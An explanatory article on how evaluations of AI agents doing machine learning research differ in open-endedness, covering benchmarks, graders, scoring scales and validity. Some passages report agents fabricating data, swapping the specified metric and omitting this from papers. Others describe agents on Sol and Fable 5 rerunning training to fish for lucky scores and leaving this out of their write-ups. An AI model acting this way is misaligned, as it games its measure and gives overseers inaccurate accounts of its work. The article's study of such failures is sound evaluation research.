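# Degrees of Open-Endedness in Evaluations of Machine Learning Research by AI

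## What a machine learning research evaluation consists of

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers in the field look for better ways to build and train such programs, and try to explain how they behave. An evaluation of machine learning research by AI gives an AI agent a piece of this work and grades the result. An agent is a language model that runs code, reads the results and acts repeatedly without step-by-step instruction. An evaluation's degree of open-endedness is how many of the research decisions it leaves to the agent. In the least open-ended evaluations, the agent has to raise a given score on a given dataset, while in the most open-ended it chooses its own research question.

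The subject matters mainly because AI companies and forecasters expect AI to automate AI research, which could make progress in AI much faster. In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a post called "When AI Builds Itself". A month later OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite both announcements and call the evidence on open-ended research thin, because most recent work tests agents on improving a fixed, narrow metric. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise finds the existing evidence, benchmarks included, insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. (A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with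 a common method of scoring.)

### The decisions in a piece of research

One question that Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For instance, a hospital's patients change over the years, and a model trained on earlier patients may make errors on later ones without warning.

Choosing that question is itself a decision, and for many researchers the hardest one. The researcher then forms a hypothesis, for example that the model's internal activity changes in a recognisable way when the data drift. To test it, the researcher needs data, and can look for tables in which a real drift occurred or alter some tables artificially. The researcher also needs baselines, which are existing methods or starting solutions to compare with the new method. A weak baseline makes almost any new method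 look good. The researcher must also choose a measure of success, such as the share of drifts that the detector catches at a given rate of false alarms. The experiments start only then. Programs crash, and runs have to be repeated because training involves chance and a single run proves little. Finally, the researcher judges whether the evidence suffices and writes up the work.

In practice, researchers go through this chain more than once. After a failed experiment, a researcher may return to the data or the hypothesis, or choose a different question. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent cannot make these decisions by optimizing a metric, because no metric indicates which hypotheses to consider, what evidence would settle the question, or when to start over.

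Researchers usually split their data into a training set, from which the program learns, a validation set, on which they compare versions of the program, and a held-out test set, which they don't use until the end. If they choose the best of fifty versions by test score, they will partly be selecting for luck, and the reported score will be too high. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 research tasks, enforces this separation in software. The agent sees only validation results while it works. When its budget runs out, the framework takes the version with the best validation results and runs it once on the test data.

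Agents make mistakes at these points when evaluators leave the decisions to them. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry a project from hypothesis to finished paper. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They made 20 datasets of rising difficulty, gave them meaningless names, listed the best existing score beside each, and told the systems to pick four. The systems tended to pick datasets with high existing scores, which were easier, or the first few on the list. In other trials, the systems sometimes replaced the measure the user had specified. They also sometimes made up data or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. Neither system trained on the test data, but both chose which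 experiments to report after seeing the test results.

An evaluator who chooses the dataset and the measure in advance prevents most of these errors, but learns nothing about whether the agent would have chosen them well.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation is a package with five parts: a task statement, starting materials, a budget, the agent itself and a grader.

The task statement can be very short. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) defines each of its 20 tasks by a problem, a dataset and a metric. In one task, the agent must build a program that solves mathematical word problems from the SVAMP dataset, and the metric is accuracy, the share of right answers. Kirgis and colleagues instead stated a research question and asked for a paper worthy of a leading AI conference.

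Evaluations give agents very different starting materials, which determine many research decisions before the agent begins. AIRS-Bench supplies data but no baseline code. In *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), the agent receives a published paper, its code, the dataset and the baseline's results, and has to beat the baseline. *MLS-Bench* (2026) marks the regions of the code that the agent may edit. It includes at least three strong human baselines for each task and tests every solution in at least three settings to see whether an improvement carries over to other data or larger models. *ResearchGym* (2026) uses its baselines as a lower bound and the original paper's solution as a "soft upper bound" that an agent might beat.

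The budget covers time, computing and use of the language model. An AIRS-Bench run lasts 24 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most machine learning runs on, and the team ran each task at least ten times. Kirgis and colleagues allowed six days, $3,000 of model usage and further credits for GPUs. FML-bench limits the number of steps instead. A step is one run of the program on the validation data, so deliberation between steps does not count toward the limit.

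The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Lupidi and colleagues tried the same models in different scaffolds. In the simplest, the model got one attempt at a solution. In a "greedy" scaffold, it drafted several programs, repaired those that crashed and kept improving the most promising. GPT-4o and CWM scored far higher in the greedy scaffold than with one attempt. Those models are now old, but a score still measures the model and scaffold together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, makes the same point. A low score may therefore reflect a poor scaffold, and checking this requires running the model in a second one.

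### Graders and what they see

The simplest grader is a verifier, a program that scores a result without judgment by a person or a model. In AIRS-Bench, the agent usually receives the test data without the correct answers and submits a file of predictions. A script then compares the predictions with the answers and returns a number.

Even here somebody has to decide what the number is worth. To average over tasks with different metrics, Lupidi and colleagues put every result on a common scale, where 0 is the worst score that any agent got on the task and 1 is the best published human result. They first transform each raw score s by

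φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − s_opt|,

where s_opt is the best score possible. The normalised score is then

(φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min)),

where s_min is the worst agent's score and s_sota the published one. The logarithm makes a step from 90% to 99% accuracy count as much as a step from 99% to 99.9%, since both cut the remaining errors tenfold. On the word problems the published result is 0.942. Suppose the worst agent got 0.50 and another got 0.90. The second agent's normalised score is about 0.75, whereas a plain linear scale would give it 0.90. Both calculations are exact, and they leave rather different impressions of how close the agent came.

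When a script cannot grade the work, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades it, usually against a rubric (a written list of criteria applied one by one). In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and wrote a rubric for each paper with one of its authors. Each rubric is a tree whose root is the replication of the whole paper. The root branches into the paper's main contributions, and these branch further until they reach single requirements that a submission either meets or fails. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these requirements. Each parent's score is a weighted average of its children's scores, so the pass and fail marks combine into one percentage for the whole replication.

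PaperBench's judge grades the bottom requirements one at a time. It receives the source files for a requirement about the code, but only the outputs and the log of the run for one about a result. The judge cost about $66 per submission, while a human expert needed tens of hours. It reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grades. F1 combines the share of a grader's positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds, and its maximum is 1. Random guessing got 0.49 on the same test, so the judge is good but still some way from matching an expert.

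Human experts are the third kind of grader, and evaluators generally check the other two against them. In the shadow evaluations that Kirgis and colleagues ran, an agent tries to answer the research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's own authors grade its answer. The study covered only two papers because this method needs graders who already know the question and can spend days on a review.

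Evaluation designers choose what the grader sees as well as who grades. A verifier usually gets predictions or a program and returns a number, while judges and reviewers mostly read a report. Any of them could also be given the full record of the run, including every command, result and piece of reasoning the agent produced. To measure how much this record helps, Luo and colleagues had a language model look for the kinds of flaw described above. It judged correctly 51% of the time with only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time with the logs and code.

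A report can mislead by omitting or playing down how a score was obtained. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, describes a test in which agents had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Two of the agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, made little progress and started repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. In its own record, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Repeating runs to get a lucky score is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score by means that do not achieve what the score was meant to measure.

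A score alone can leave out just as much, including how the agent reached it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from much of the shadow-evaluation team, gives the example of an agent that fixes a bug. The test passes whether the agent understood the fault or copied the fix from the project's history.

### Reliability and validity

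Scoring reliability is the extent to which the same work would get the same score if it were graded again, by the same grader or a different one. It is separate from variation in the agent's performance, which repeated runs address. An agent may do well on one run and badly on the next, yet each submission can still get a stable score.

A verifier that checks fixed predictions against fixed answers is about as reliable as a grader can be. The reliability of LLM judges depends heavily on whether they have an answer key. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports correlations between the judgments of models on two panels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On machine learning papers, the correlations were 0.90 to 0.93 when the models judged whether a review had caught an error that the researchers had planted, but only 0.37 to 0.53 when they judged whether a criticism of an unaltered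 paper was justified. Human experts also disagree on judgments without an answer key. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts' scores for 72 research ideas correlated at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, so the model could substitute for an expert about as well as another expert could, on a task where experts differ a lot.

Validity is whether a score measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, a program might mark a model's answers to a mathematics test and give the model 96 out of 100 every time it marks them. If the test's questions and answers are all on the internet and the model memorised them, the score is perfectly reliable but is almost no evidence of mathematical reasoning.

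In Epoch AI's test, the evaluators compared the agents' inventions with a method from a recent paper that the first models tested had never seen. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and had probably seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. Owen and Bye attributed the score mostly to memorisation. The score was therefore not a valid measure of the ability to discover something, even if the test computed it accurately.

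LLM judges can fail in this way too. *LitReview Arena* (2026) compared literature reviews by people and by models using Elo ratings, which turn the results of many pairwise comparisons into one number. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but an LLM judge rated them at 310 for overall usefulness and rated GPT-5.2's drafts at 2,490. A judge that favors machine-written text this strongly could give the same verdict every time and still not measure quality.

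*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Ease of scoring also influences what evaluators choose to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automating grading favours abilities that machines can readily score over those the evaluator cares about. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgments on a representative sample. In machine learning research, *MLRC-Bench* (2025) notes that competition-style tasks are easy to score but seldom require new ideas, while whole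 research projects require new ideas but lack a reliable baseline for scoring the result objectively.

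## Four degrees of open-endedness

Competition-style tasks and whole research projects differ in who chooses the question, the method, and the measure of success, and who decides when the work is done. In a fixed-metric task, the agent must improve a given number on given data, and that number is the result. In a fixed-goal task, the evaluator states what the agent must achieve and the agent chooses the method. In an open-question task, the evaluator gives a research question and the agent decides what evidence would answer it. In a self-directed task, the agent also chooses the question, and the evaluator sets at most a field.

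| Degree | Question | Method | Measure of success | When the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-metric task | Evaluator | Agent, within the rules | Evaluator: a number on given data | Evaluator: at the end of the budget |
| Fixed-goal task | Evaluator, as a goal to reach | Agent | Evaluator sets the condition; agent chooses the experiments that show it holds | Agent, once it judges that the condition holds |
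| Open-question task | Evaluator | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Self-directed task | Agent, within a field at most | Agent | Agent | Agent |

The "measure of success" is the measure used in the research itself, such as the share of drifts that a detector catches, rather than the evaluator's grade. Evaluators grade self-directed research too, but the two are normally the same number only in a fixed-metric task. Every evaluation has a budget, so the last column concerns who decides that there is enough evidence while there is still time to gather more.

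### One subject at four degrees

Training small language models can supply a task at each degree. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The validation loss is its loss on text it did not train on.

One fixed-metric task is to lower the validation loss of a training script in eight hours. The evaluator supplies the script, the text and a GPU. The agent can change the model's architecture or how the model learns, and can check the loss after every change. The grader then runs the edited script and reads off the loss. A loss of 3.22 is clearly lower than the original 3.30, but people can still dispute whether the agent kept the validation text out of training, and whether two runs of the unedited script would differ by as much. A careful evaluator also scores the final script on a held-out test set. Kirgis and colleagues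 list a real example of this kind of task, Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, in which an agent makes many short attempts to improve the training code of a small model.

"Devise a training method that reaches a set loss with less data than the baseline" is a fixed-goal task. Suppose the set loss is 3.30 and the baseline needs a billion words to reach it. The agent could filter out uninformative text, go over the same text several times, or start with easy text. It submits its method as code, with a report on the experiments, and the grader can rerun the code to count the words. Even if the count is 600 million, the method itself may have saved nothing, because the agent may have tuned the learning rate (how much the model is adjusted at each training step) for its own method and left the baseline's poorly tuned. The grader also has to decide whether text that the model reads twice counts twice,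 and whether the agent may use text generated by a larger model that learned from far more data.

The fixed-metric task and the fixed-goal task are easy to confuse because both involve a number. An agent that gets the best possible number without breaking a rule has succeeded at the fixed-metric task, but it could still fail the fixed-goal task as stated, because there the number is only evidence about the method.

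"When is learning-rate warm-up needed, and why?" is an open question. Many training scripts use warm-up, meaning they begin with a very low learning rate and raise it over the early steps. The agent has to decide what "needed" means, for example that training collapses without warm-up or only that it ends with a slightly higher loss. The agent also chooses which models to train, which settings to vary and how many repetitions to run. The grader receives a report with an answer, plus the code and logs if the evaluator collects them. Suppose the report concludes that models need warm-up only above a certain learning rate, because early adjustments are too large while the model is still close to its random starting point. Two graders could agree on every number in the report and still give it different scores. One might accept the conclusion as a practical rule, while the other might object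 that several other explanations also predict that smaller early steps help, and that no experiment in the report distinguishes between them.

"Find out something worth knowing about training small language models" is a self-directed task. The agent might choose the warm-up question or study what happens when the training text contains duplicates. The grader again receives a report, which is open to all the same disputes as the warm-up answer. Graders can also disagree about whether the finding was worth having and whether researchers already knew it. An agent could pick a question with a nearly certain answer and investigate it flawlessly, and graders would have to decide how much credit that deserves. Agents are also harder to compare, because two agents given the same instruction may work on different problems.

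### Difficulty, duration and autonomy

A task can leave an agent very few decisions and still be hard. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues gave agents a finished paper, with clarifications from its authors, and barred them from using the authors' code. The paper gives the question, method, datasets, measures and expected results. The agent works out the details that the paper omits and decides what to do first in the time available. It submits code with a script that must regenerate the results on a fresh machine, so it gets no credit for copying them from the paper into a file.

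The best agent of April 2025, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people who had or were working towards machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours. Models have improved a great deal since, but replication can still be hard for them. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), from UniPat AI, applies the idea mostly outside machine learning, with 93 tasks in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics. It tested ten agent configurations, including one with GPT-6 Astra. The highest average rubric score was 59%, and the best configuration fully reproduced (scored above 90% on) only 13 of the 93 results.

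These tasks leave the agent some choices. In chemistry, for example, it may have to pick numerical tolerances that the paper does not give. But much of the difficulty comes from operating specialised software and showing that a computation is sound, which is hard no matter who chose the question. A self-directed task can be much easier if the agent chooses an easy question.

Open-endedness is also separate from duration. The time limits in *PAPERBENCHX* run from 4 to 72 hours, but the target is always fixed. In an Anthropic experiment, several agents worked in parallel on ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Kirgis and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, describe this experiment as long-horizon but scored by a verifier. Conversely, an evaluator could ask the warm-up question and allow only one hour.

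Openness is perhaps easiest to confuse with autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and measure agents, describes autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Autonomy in this sense is about supervision during the work, while openness is about how much the assignment specifies beforehand. An agent that tunes a training script unsupervised for a week is highly autonomous, but its task is still a fixed-metric one. A student who chose a thesis topic alone has a more open task, even if they ask a supervisor for advice every day.

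*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how autonomy and open-endedness can vary separately. It defines five levels of autonomy by the role of the agent's user, and treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. It applies all five levels to the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, so only the user's involvement changes and the request stays equally open. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI in mathematics and machine learning, describes a highest level of autonomy at which the agent works by itself for hours or days. The human researcher still provides an idea or a question and outlines the goals, metrics and constraints, so that level could include a fixed-metric task.

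Other definitions tie autonomy to difficulty. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) first sorts tasks by complexity and computes the agent's success rate at each level k:

SR(k) = (tasks of complexity k that the agent completes) / (all tasks of complexity k).

An agent's autonomy level is the highest complexity level at which its success rate passes a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks at level 1, 85% at level 2 and 60% at level 3 has an autonomy level of 2. This is a reasonable guide to how much work people can give the agent without checking the results. But the agent could reach a high level without choosing a measure or a question.

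The distinction matters when companies report how much of their research AI performs. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development and works fully autonomously on no measured part of it. Because the 26% is an aggregate, it could consist largely of tuning against known metrics, or it could include decisions about which research directions to pursue. These two cases would have quite different implications for the automation of research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* calls for companies to show automation levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

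### Open tasks and judgment-based grading

PaperBench also shows that the type of grader is a poor guide to how open-ended a task is. An LLM judge applies its rubrics, but the agent chooses almost nothing. By the definitions above, PaperBench falls below all four degrees. It is less open-ended than a fixed-metric task because the paper the agent replicates fixes the method as well. Starace and colleagues needed a judge because a replication has hundreds of parts that no single number can cover.

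The evaluator decides what the agent should replicate, but the agent never sees the rubric and has to infer this from the paper. The task can therefore feel more open than it is. The agent gets no credit for running a different experiment, even if it concludes that the experiment would test the paper's claim better.

A change in grading can also change the score a lot, even when the agent has the same choices. Starace and colleagues made a cheaper version of PaperBench in which the code is never run and the judge checks only whether it looks right. With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one.

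Evaluators can score equally closed tasks without a judge. In RExBench, which Kirgis and colleagues include in their survey, experts wrote 12 extensions to published papers and supplied the hypotheses and instructions. The agent implements the extensions, and the evaluators run its code and check the results against criteria set in advance. A fixed-metric task also has a verifier, but it gives the agent far more freedom to choose its method.

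"Open-ended" therefore has several meanings. Starace and colleagues apply the word to RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, but note that most of these come with a scoring function. *PAPERBENCHX* describes the benchmark's objectives as improving metrics, which makes RE-Bench's tasks fixed-metric by the definitions used here. Starace and colleagues presumably call the problems open-ended because there are many possible ways to raise the score.

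MLR-Bench gives agents research topics taken from workshops. Kirgis and colleagues classify it in two different ways in the same paper, though they describe it the same way each time. The main text lists it under "Automatically verifiable tasks", and the appendix lists it under "LLM-graded open-ended research tasks", beside PaperBench. The main text divides evaluations by whether people do the grading, so it groups LLM judges with verifiers, while the appendix gives LLM judges their own group. Neither arrangement separates tasks by what the agent decides. By that criterion, MLR-Bench is at least an open-question evaluation, and PaperBench belongs at the other end of the range.

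Open tasks and judges often occur together because an evaluator who lets the agent choose the measure usually can't write a program in advance to check the result. But the use of a judge is only weak evidence that a task is open, because evaluators also use judges when the work is merely long or has many parts.

### Published level schemes

Two published scales have a top level called "open-ended", but the term means something different in each. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) wrote 82 tasks modelled on a research intern's work and sorted them into four levels of scope. S1, "adaptation", covers well-defined subtasks under human guidance (32% of the tasks). S2, "integration", combines several tools or components (28%). S3, "innovation", requires an intellectual contribution with little guidance (27%). S4, "open-ended", covers ambiguous problems that the agent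 must define for itself (13%, or about 11 tasks).

These levels differ in several respects. The step from S1 to S2 adds complexity, the step to S3 adds originality and reduces guidance, and S4 adds the need to define the problem. The team also assigned the levels after writing the tasks, so no task has both an S1 and an S4 version that could be compared to isolate the effect of openness. Every task, even at S4, has a reference solution and a test script that returns pass or fail. An agent at S4 may have to work out what the problem is, but Wang and colleagues have already decided what counts as solving it. The S4 tasks may well test judgment, as intended, but they are not open questions in the sense used here.

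*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) proposes six levels of autonomy for systems that automate science, including those that run physical laboratories. The levels describe how much people intervene. The last column of the table below gives the nearest degree of open-endedness for each level, though the matches are only approximate.

| Level | What the system does | What people decide | Nearest degree |
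|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs the calculations and searches that people request | The question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions | None |
| 1: Task autonomy | Does one bounded task, such as optimising a specified function | The task, the inputs and the interpretation | Fixed-metric |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses | The research programme, with repeated interventions | None |
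| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments within a set question | The objective, the available actions and the limits | Fixed-metric or fixed-goal |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Forms subsidiary questions and tests hypotheses in a broad domain | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points | Open-question |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process | Self-directed |

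Level 2 has no counterpart among the degrees because it is defined by how often people step in, which they could do in a task of any degree. The top of the scale corresponds better, since a Level 5 system can't work without people unless it also chooses its own problems. King wants researchers to report autonomy separately from capability, reliability, scientific significance and other things. In King's example, a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. Degrees of open-endedness likewise describe the task, not how well an agent does it.

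Scales written specifically for AI research differ on whether the AI chooses the objectives at the highest level. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model for mathematics and search, has five levels. At L4 the AI plans, executes and iterates within objectives that people define, and at L5 it also identifies the objectives. The highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* is therefore closer to L4 than to L5, so a claim that an agent has reached "the top level" means little unless readers know which scale it refers to.

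Nine core contributors to *ZGCM-1* rated the AI's autonomy in 11 categories of their own work. Operational tasks such as experimentation and deployment reached L4. The design of model architectures and learning algorithms was rated L2, with no rating above L3. One team's self-assessments are only suggestive, but they make it seem misleading to assign a single level to a whole project. An evaluation can be just as uneven if it gives the agent complete control over experiments but none over the choice of data.

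### Where the degrees form an order

As defined, each degree after the first leaves the agent every decision that the previous one did and adds at least one more. An agent with a fixed goal still chooses its method but must also show that it has reached the goal. With an open question, it also chooses the measure, and in a self-directed task, it chooses the question as well.

Evaluations don't have to follow this sequence. If either the evaluator or the agent makes each of the four decisions, there are sixteen combinations, and many pairs of them can't be ranked by open-endedness. For example, one evaluator might prescribe the method and leave the measure open, while another does the reverse, and neither task is more open-ended. Counting the decisions left to the agent doesn't produce a ranking either, because choosing a question and choosing when to stop give the agent different amounts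 of freedom.

If an evaluation lets the agent choose the question, it generally has to leave the measure open too, because the evaluator can't fix a specific measure in advance for a question they don't know. If the evaluator fixes one anyway, such as validation loss, the agent can choose only how to lower that loss.

An evaluation can also fix the question but leave the measure of success open. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific domains. The agent learns what earlier research had established and what remained unexplained, but not the method or findings of the paper behind the task. In 30 of the tasks it also has an explicit target, such as the best human result on a metric. In the other 70, it gets no feedback from its environment on whether it is getting closer. The agent chooses its method in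 both groups, so the main difference is that in the second it must also decide how to measure progress.

Fei and colleagues found that they could not vary the measure without also changing the kind of research. The tasks with targets were all incremental advances, which either extended work to new conditions or corrected a method. The tasks that involved explaining a mechanism, reconciling conflicting findings or overturning a consensus all lacked targets. The team therefore reports the two groups separately and does not compare them. The kind of research partly determines which measures an evaluator can fix, so a gap in scores between open and closed tasks may reflect the kind of research as much as the openness.

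The measure can also be open while the method is partly fixed. One of the two research questions that Kirgis and colleagues used was whether people can break down, measure and control a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour. The agent had to intervene on the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and could not use the rival approach of altering the model's internal activity as it runs. But the agent could choose how to measure a persona, and it mainly counted how many of the model's words came from a fixed list for each trait. The expert who graded the work called this "a weak and potentially circular measure", since training a model on typically cheerful text and then counting cheerful words could make the agent's control of the persona look better than it was.

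Their other question, on detecting harmful drift in data, falls between a fixed goal and an open question. It begins "Design, theoretically justify, and empirically validate a deployment-time detector" and specifies what the detector receives and when it should raise an alarm. On that wording it is a fixed-goal task. But the alarm should sound when accuracy is "materially worse", which the question doesn't quantify, and the agent had to choose the datasets, the kinds of drift and the rival methods to test against. The classification affects how to grade the outcome. The agent's early detectors failed, and it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. A sound argument for that conclusion would be a good answer to an open question but would not meet a fixed goal. The agent's argument was not sound, so the grader could reject the paper under either classification.

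The decision about when to stop can vary independently of the other three. In most PaperBench runs the agent could end its attempt at any time, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently stopped early, reporting either that it had finished or that it had hit a problem it couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then removed the option to stop and prompted the agents to work piece by piece. o1's score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% and the smaller o3-mini's from 2.6% to 8.5%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 21.0% to 16.1%. Because the prompts changed too, these differences can't be attributed entirely to the stopping rule. But the papers and rubrics were the same in both set-ups, and o1 moved from below Claude to above it. An evaluation that reports only its question and grader omits a decision that can affect scores this much.

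## Tasks that fix the metric

A program can usually score a fixed-metric task, so these tasks are easy to repeat. Many of the best-known evaluations of machine learning research by AI use them.

### How a run proceeds

One AIRS-Bench task uses SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, a program has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The agent receives a description of the problem, training pairs with the right answers, test pairs without them, and the code that will compute its accuracy. Lupidi and colleagues do not tell the agent the best published accuracy or how researchers achieved it.

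AIRS-Bench supplies no starting code, so the agent must first write a program that runs. Many other evaluations supply a working program, and the agent begins by measuring that program's performance. In both cases, the agent then repeatedly proposes a change, edits the code, retrains the model and uses the new validation score to help decide what to try next. The simplest strategy is to keep a change if the validation score improves and undo it otherwise. More elaborate strategies keep several versions of the program and choose which one to develop further.

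The simple strategy of keeping a change only if it helps is hard to beat. *FML-bench* compared six agents that all used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and differed only in strategy. Autoresearch, which follows the simple strategy, had an average normalised improvement of 0.192. The best of the six, which searched a branching tree of versions and kept a written journal, had 0.193. Autoresearch did well where small edits often helped and stalled where most edits failed. A seventh agent, which began like Autoresearch and broadened its search once progress stopped, scored higher than both.

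When the budget runs out, a script scores the best version on the test data. On SICK, the best published accuracy was 90.5%, from a single language model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the SICK pairs. The most successful agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, reached 93.1% through careful engineering with well-known components. It trained RoBERTa and a second model, DeBERTa, and then trained a small third model to combine their outputs. To keep the third model from relying on answers that the first two had memorised, the agent split the training pairs into five parts and collected outputs for each part from models trained on the other four.

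### From a result to a score

The logarithmic scale in AIRS-Bench gives the worst agent 0 and the best published result 1. Suppose the optimum is 1.0, the worst agent got 0.60, the best published result is 0.90, and another agent got 0.84. The distances from the optimum are 0.40, 0.10 and 0.16, so φ, the negative logarithm of the distance, is 0.398, 1 and 0.796. That agent's score is (0.796 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398), or about 0.66. A linear scale would give 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.80.

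| Agent's accuracy | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (worst agent) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 (best published) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.30 | 2.66 |

Both scales are reasonable, but they differ most for results better than the published one, where one excellent result can substantially raise an agent's average on the logarithmic scale. A perfect result has no finite score on that scale.

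The score also depends on which agents the evaluators happened to test, because its zero point is the worst valid result that any agent got in any run. If a later agent got 0.20 and the evaluators updated the scale, the same accuracy of 0.84 would score 0.77 instead of 0.66. *FML-bench* avoids this by dividing the gain over the starting code by the gap between the best and worst values theoretically possible. If the starting code scored 0.60, an accuracy of 0.84 would score 0.24 on that scale.

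AIRS-Bench gives a failed run a zero, the same score as the worst working program. In the original tests only 59.3% of submissions were valid, so failures had a large effect on the averages. Of two agents that average 0.33, one might score 0.33 every time, while the other might score 0.66 in half its runs and crash in the rest. A research team would probably prefer the second agent, since the team could discard the crashes.

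The top of the scale depends on the published literature, which is stronger for some tasks than for others. Agents beat the best published result on four of the 20 tasks in at least one run. One was forecasting demand for shared rides, where the best agent had an average error of 1.153, compared with 1.185 for the published result. The published result came from a general forecasting model with no training on this dataset, whereas the agent trained a network specifically for it.

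### Kaggle medals and human experts

Kaggle is a website where people compete to get the best score on a metric the organisers set. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into tasks for agents. An agent had 24 hours and one GPU for each competition, and it won a medal if its result would have earned one on the human leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% if fewer than 250 teams entered, and in the top 10% if at least 1,000 did. The leaderboards let the researchers compare agents with people without recruiting human participants.

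The best agent of October 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. With GPT-4o, the result ranged from 0.8% to 8.7% depending on the scaffold. The two general-purpose scaffolds often ended a run early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE, built for Kaggle, kept prompting the model to improve its score. By November 2026, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reported medals in 70.7% of the competitions after 24 hours and 76.0% after 48. Both the models and the scaffolds had changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed, but agents have clearly become much better at this work.

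Comparing agents with human contestants is less straightforward. Chan and colleagues note that agents can use methods that did not exist when many of the competitions took place. Contestants, however, often had weeks or months to work. Because Kaggle often keeps the original test sets private, the team also had to make new ones for many competitions, so agents and contestants may have been scored on different data.

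In November 2024, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published RE-Bench, which made a more direct comparison by giving human experts and AI agents the same tasks and equal time. The survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes RE-Bench's seven tasks as lowering either a model's loss or a program's running time. METR collected 71 attempts by human experts. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent. METR's scale sets the score of the supplied code at zero, so these ratios compare improvements over that code.

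Agents in 2024 seem to have found the first improvements quickly and then run out of useful things to do, while people kept learning about the problem. The two-hour result probably overstates the agents' ability relative to experts, because an expert may spend much of that time getting to know the code. These figures are now out of date, since more recent agents can keep improving a result for days.

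### Results in 2026

The newest large evaluation of this kind extends well beyond machine learning. *REE* (Research Entrance Exam; Xuan, 2026) contains 100 problems from 23 domains in five broad areas of science. For each problem, the agent gets a working starter solution and has up to 12 hours to improve it. The evaluators then compare its result with an established expert solution under similar conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. According to a short news report, *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding* (EconoTimes, 2026), the final scoring used hidden tests, and GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7 also beat some of the expert solutions.

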